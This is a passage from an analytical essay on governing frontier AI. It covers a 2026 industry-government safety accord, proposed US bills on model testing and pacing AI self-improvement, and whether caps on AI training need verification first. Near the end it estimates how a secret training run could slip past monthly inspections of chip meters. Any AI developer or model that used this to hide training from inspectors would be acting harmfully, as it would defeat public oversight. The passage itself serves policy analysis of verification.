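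Bank supervision also shows that access isn't enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the US central bank concluded that its supervisors had found serious problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Embedded evaluators may similarly need someone with the power to act on what they report.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to a one-page accord on AI safety. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that the accord called for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but that Trump described it as only "morally binding". A White House task force later gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

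In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Under the plan, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an Axios report. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

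By early December, Congress had three major proposals, none of which had become law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
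| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to "verify then trust", at least for releases. The SAFE AI Act would have models tested before companies used them internally as well as before release, which matters if the main danger comes from models that help build other models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect.

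David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable because an established company can often afford new requirements more easily than a small competitor. Other critics suspect the companies of wanting too little regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a leaked draft law Anthropic had circulated in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

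These criticisms are good reasons not to let the companies choose their evaluators or control what those evaluators publish. They are weaker reasons not to have evaluators, because evidence that a company doesn't control is useful whatever the company's motives for agreeing to provide it.

### Whether limits must wait for verification

The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, argues that verification technology has to come before an agreement to limit AI. It says that nuclear rivals could agree on limits only after engineers had built ways to check them, and that the United States and China now need ways to check limits on AI. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars et al., 2026) similarly says that an arms control agreement is only as strong as the ability to verify compliance with it.

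The history of nuclear agreements only partly supports this. The 1963 treaty shows that governments can ban what they can already detect and leave the rest for later. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but allowed the arms race to continue through underground tests. Some agreements have also succeeded with very little verification, usually because neither side had much to gain by cheating.

Supporters of partial steps also point out that preparing takes time. Panda and McKeon recommend doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. The think tank IFP wants the United States to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid advances in AI. Amodei welcomed the steps the two governments have already taken towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Perry World House, a research centre at the University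 of Pennsylvania, argues that agreements on military AI would become outdated more slowly than people claim, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology. That argument doesn't apply to limits on training, because a company can use a new model as soon as it is ready.

How long a country waits for verification before joining an agreement should depend on what it would lose if the other side cheated. A country risks little by setting up a hotline, even if China or the United States sometimes fails to use it, and a government can put evaluators inside its own companies without a treaty. A strict cap on AI training is much riskier, because a country that obeyed it could fall behind one that secretly didn't.

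Detection speed is especially important for a cap. The declared run in the example took 58 days on 10,000 chips, so inspectors who read the meters every month would have had a chance to intervene. The same run could take less than six days on 100,000 chips, and monthly readings would probably reveal a secret run that short only after the company had finished it and copied the model elsewhere.
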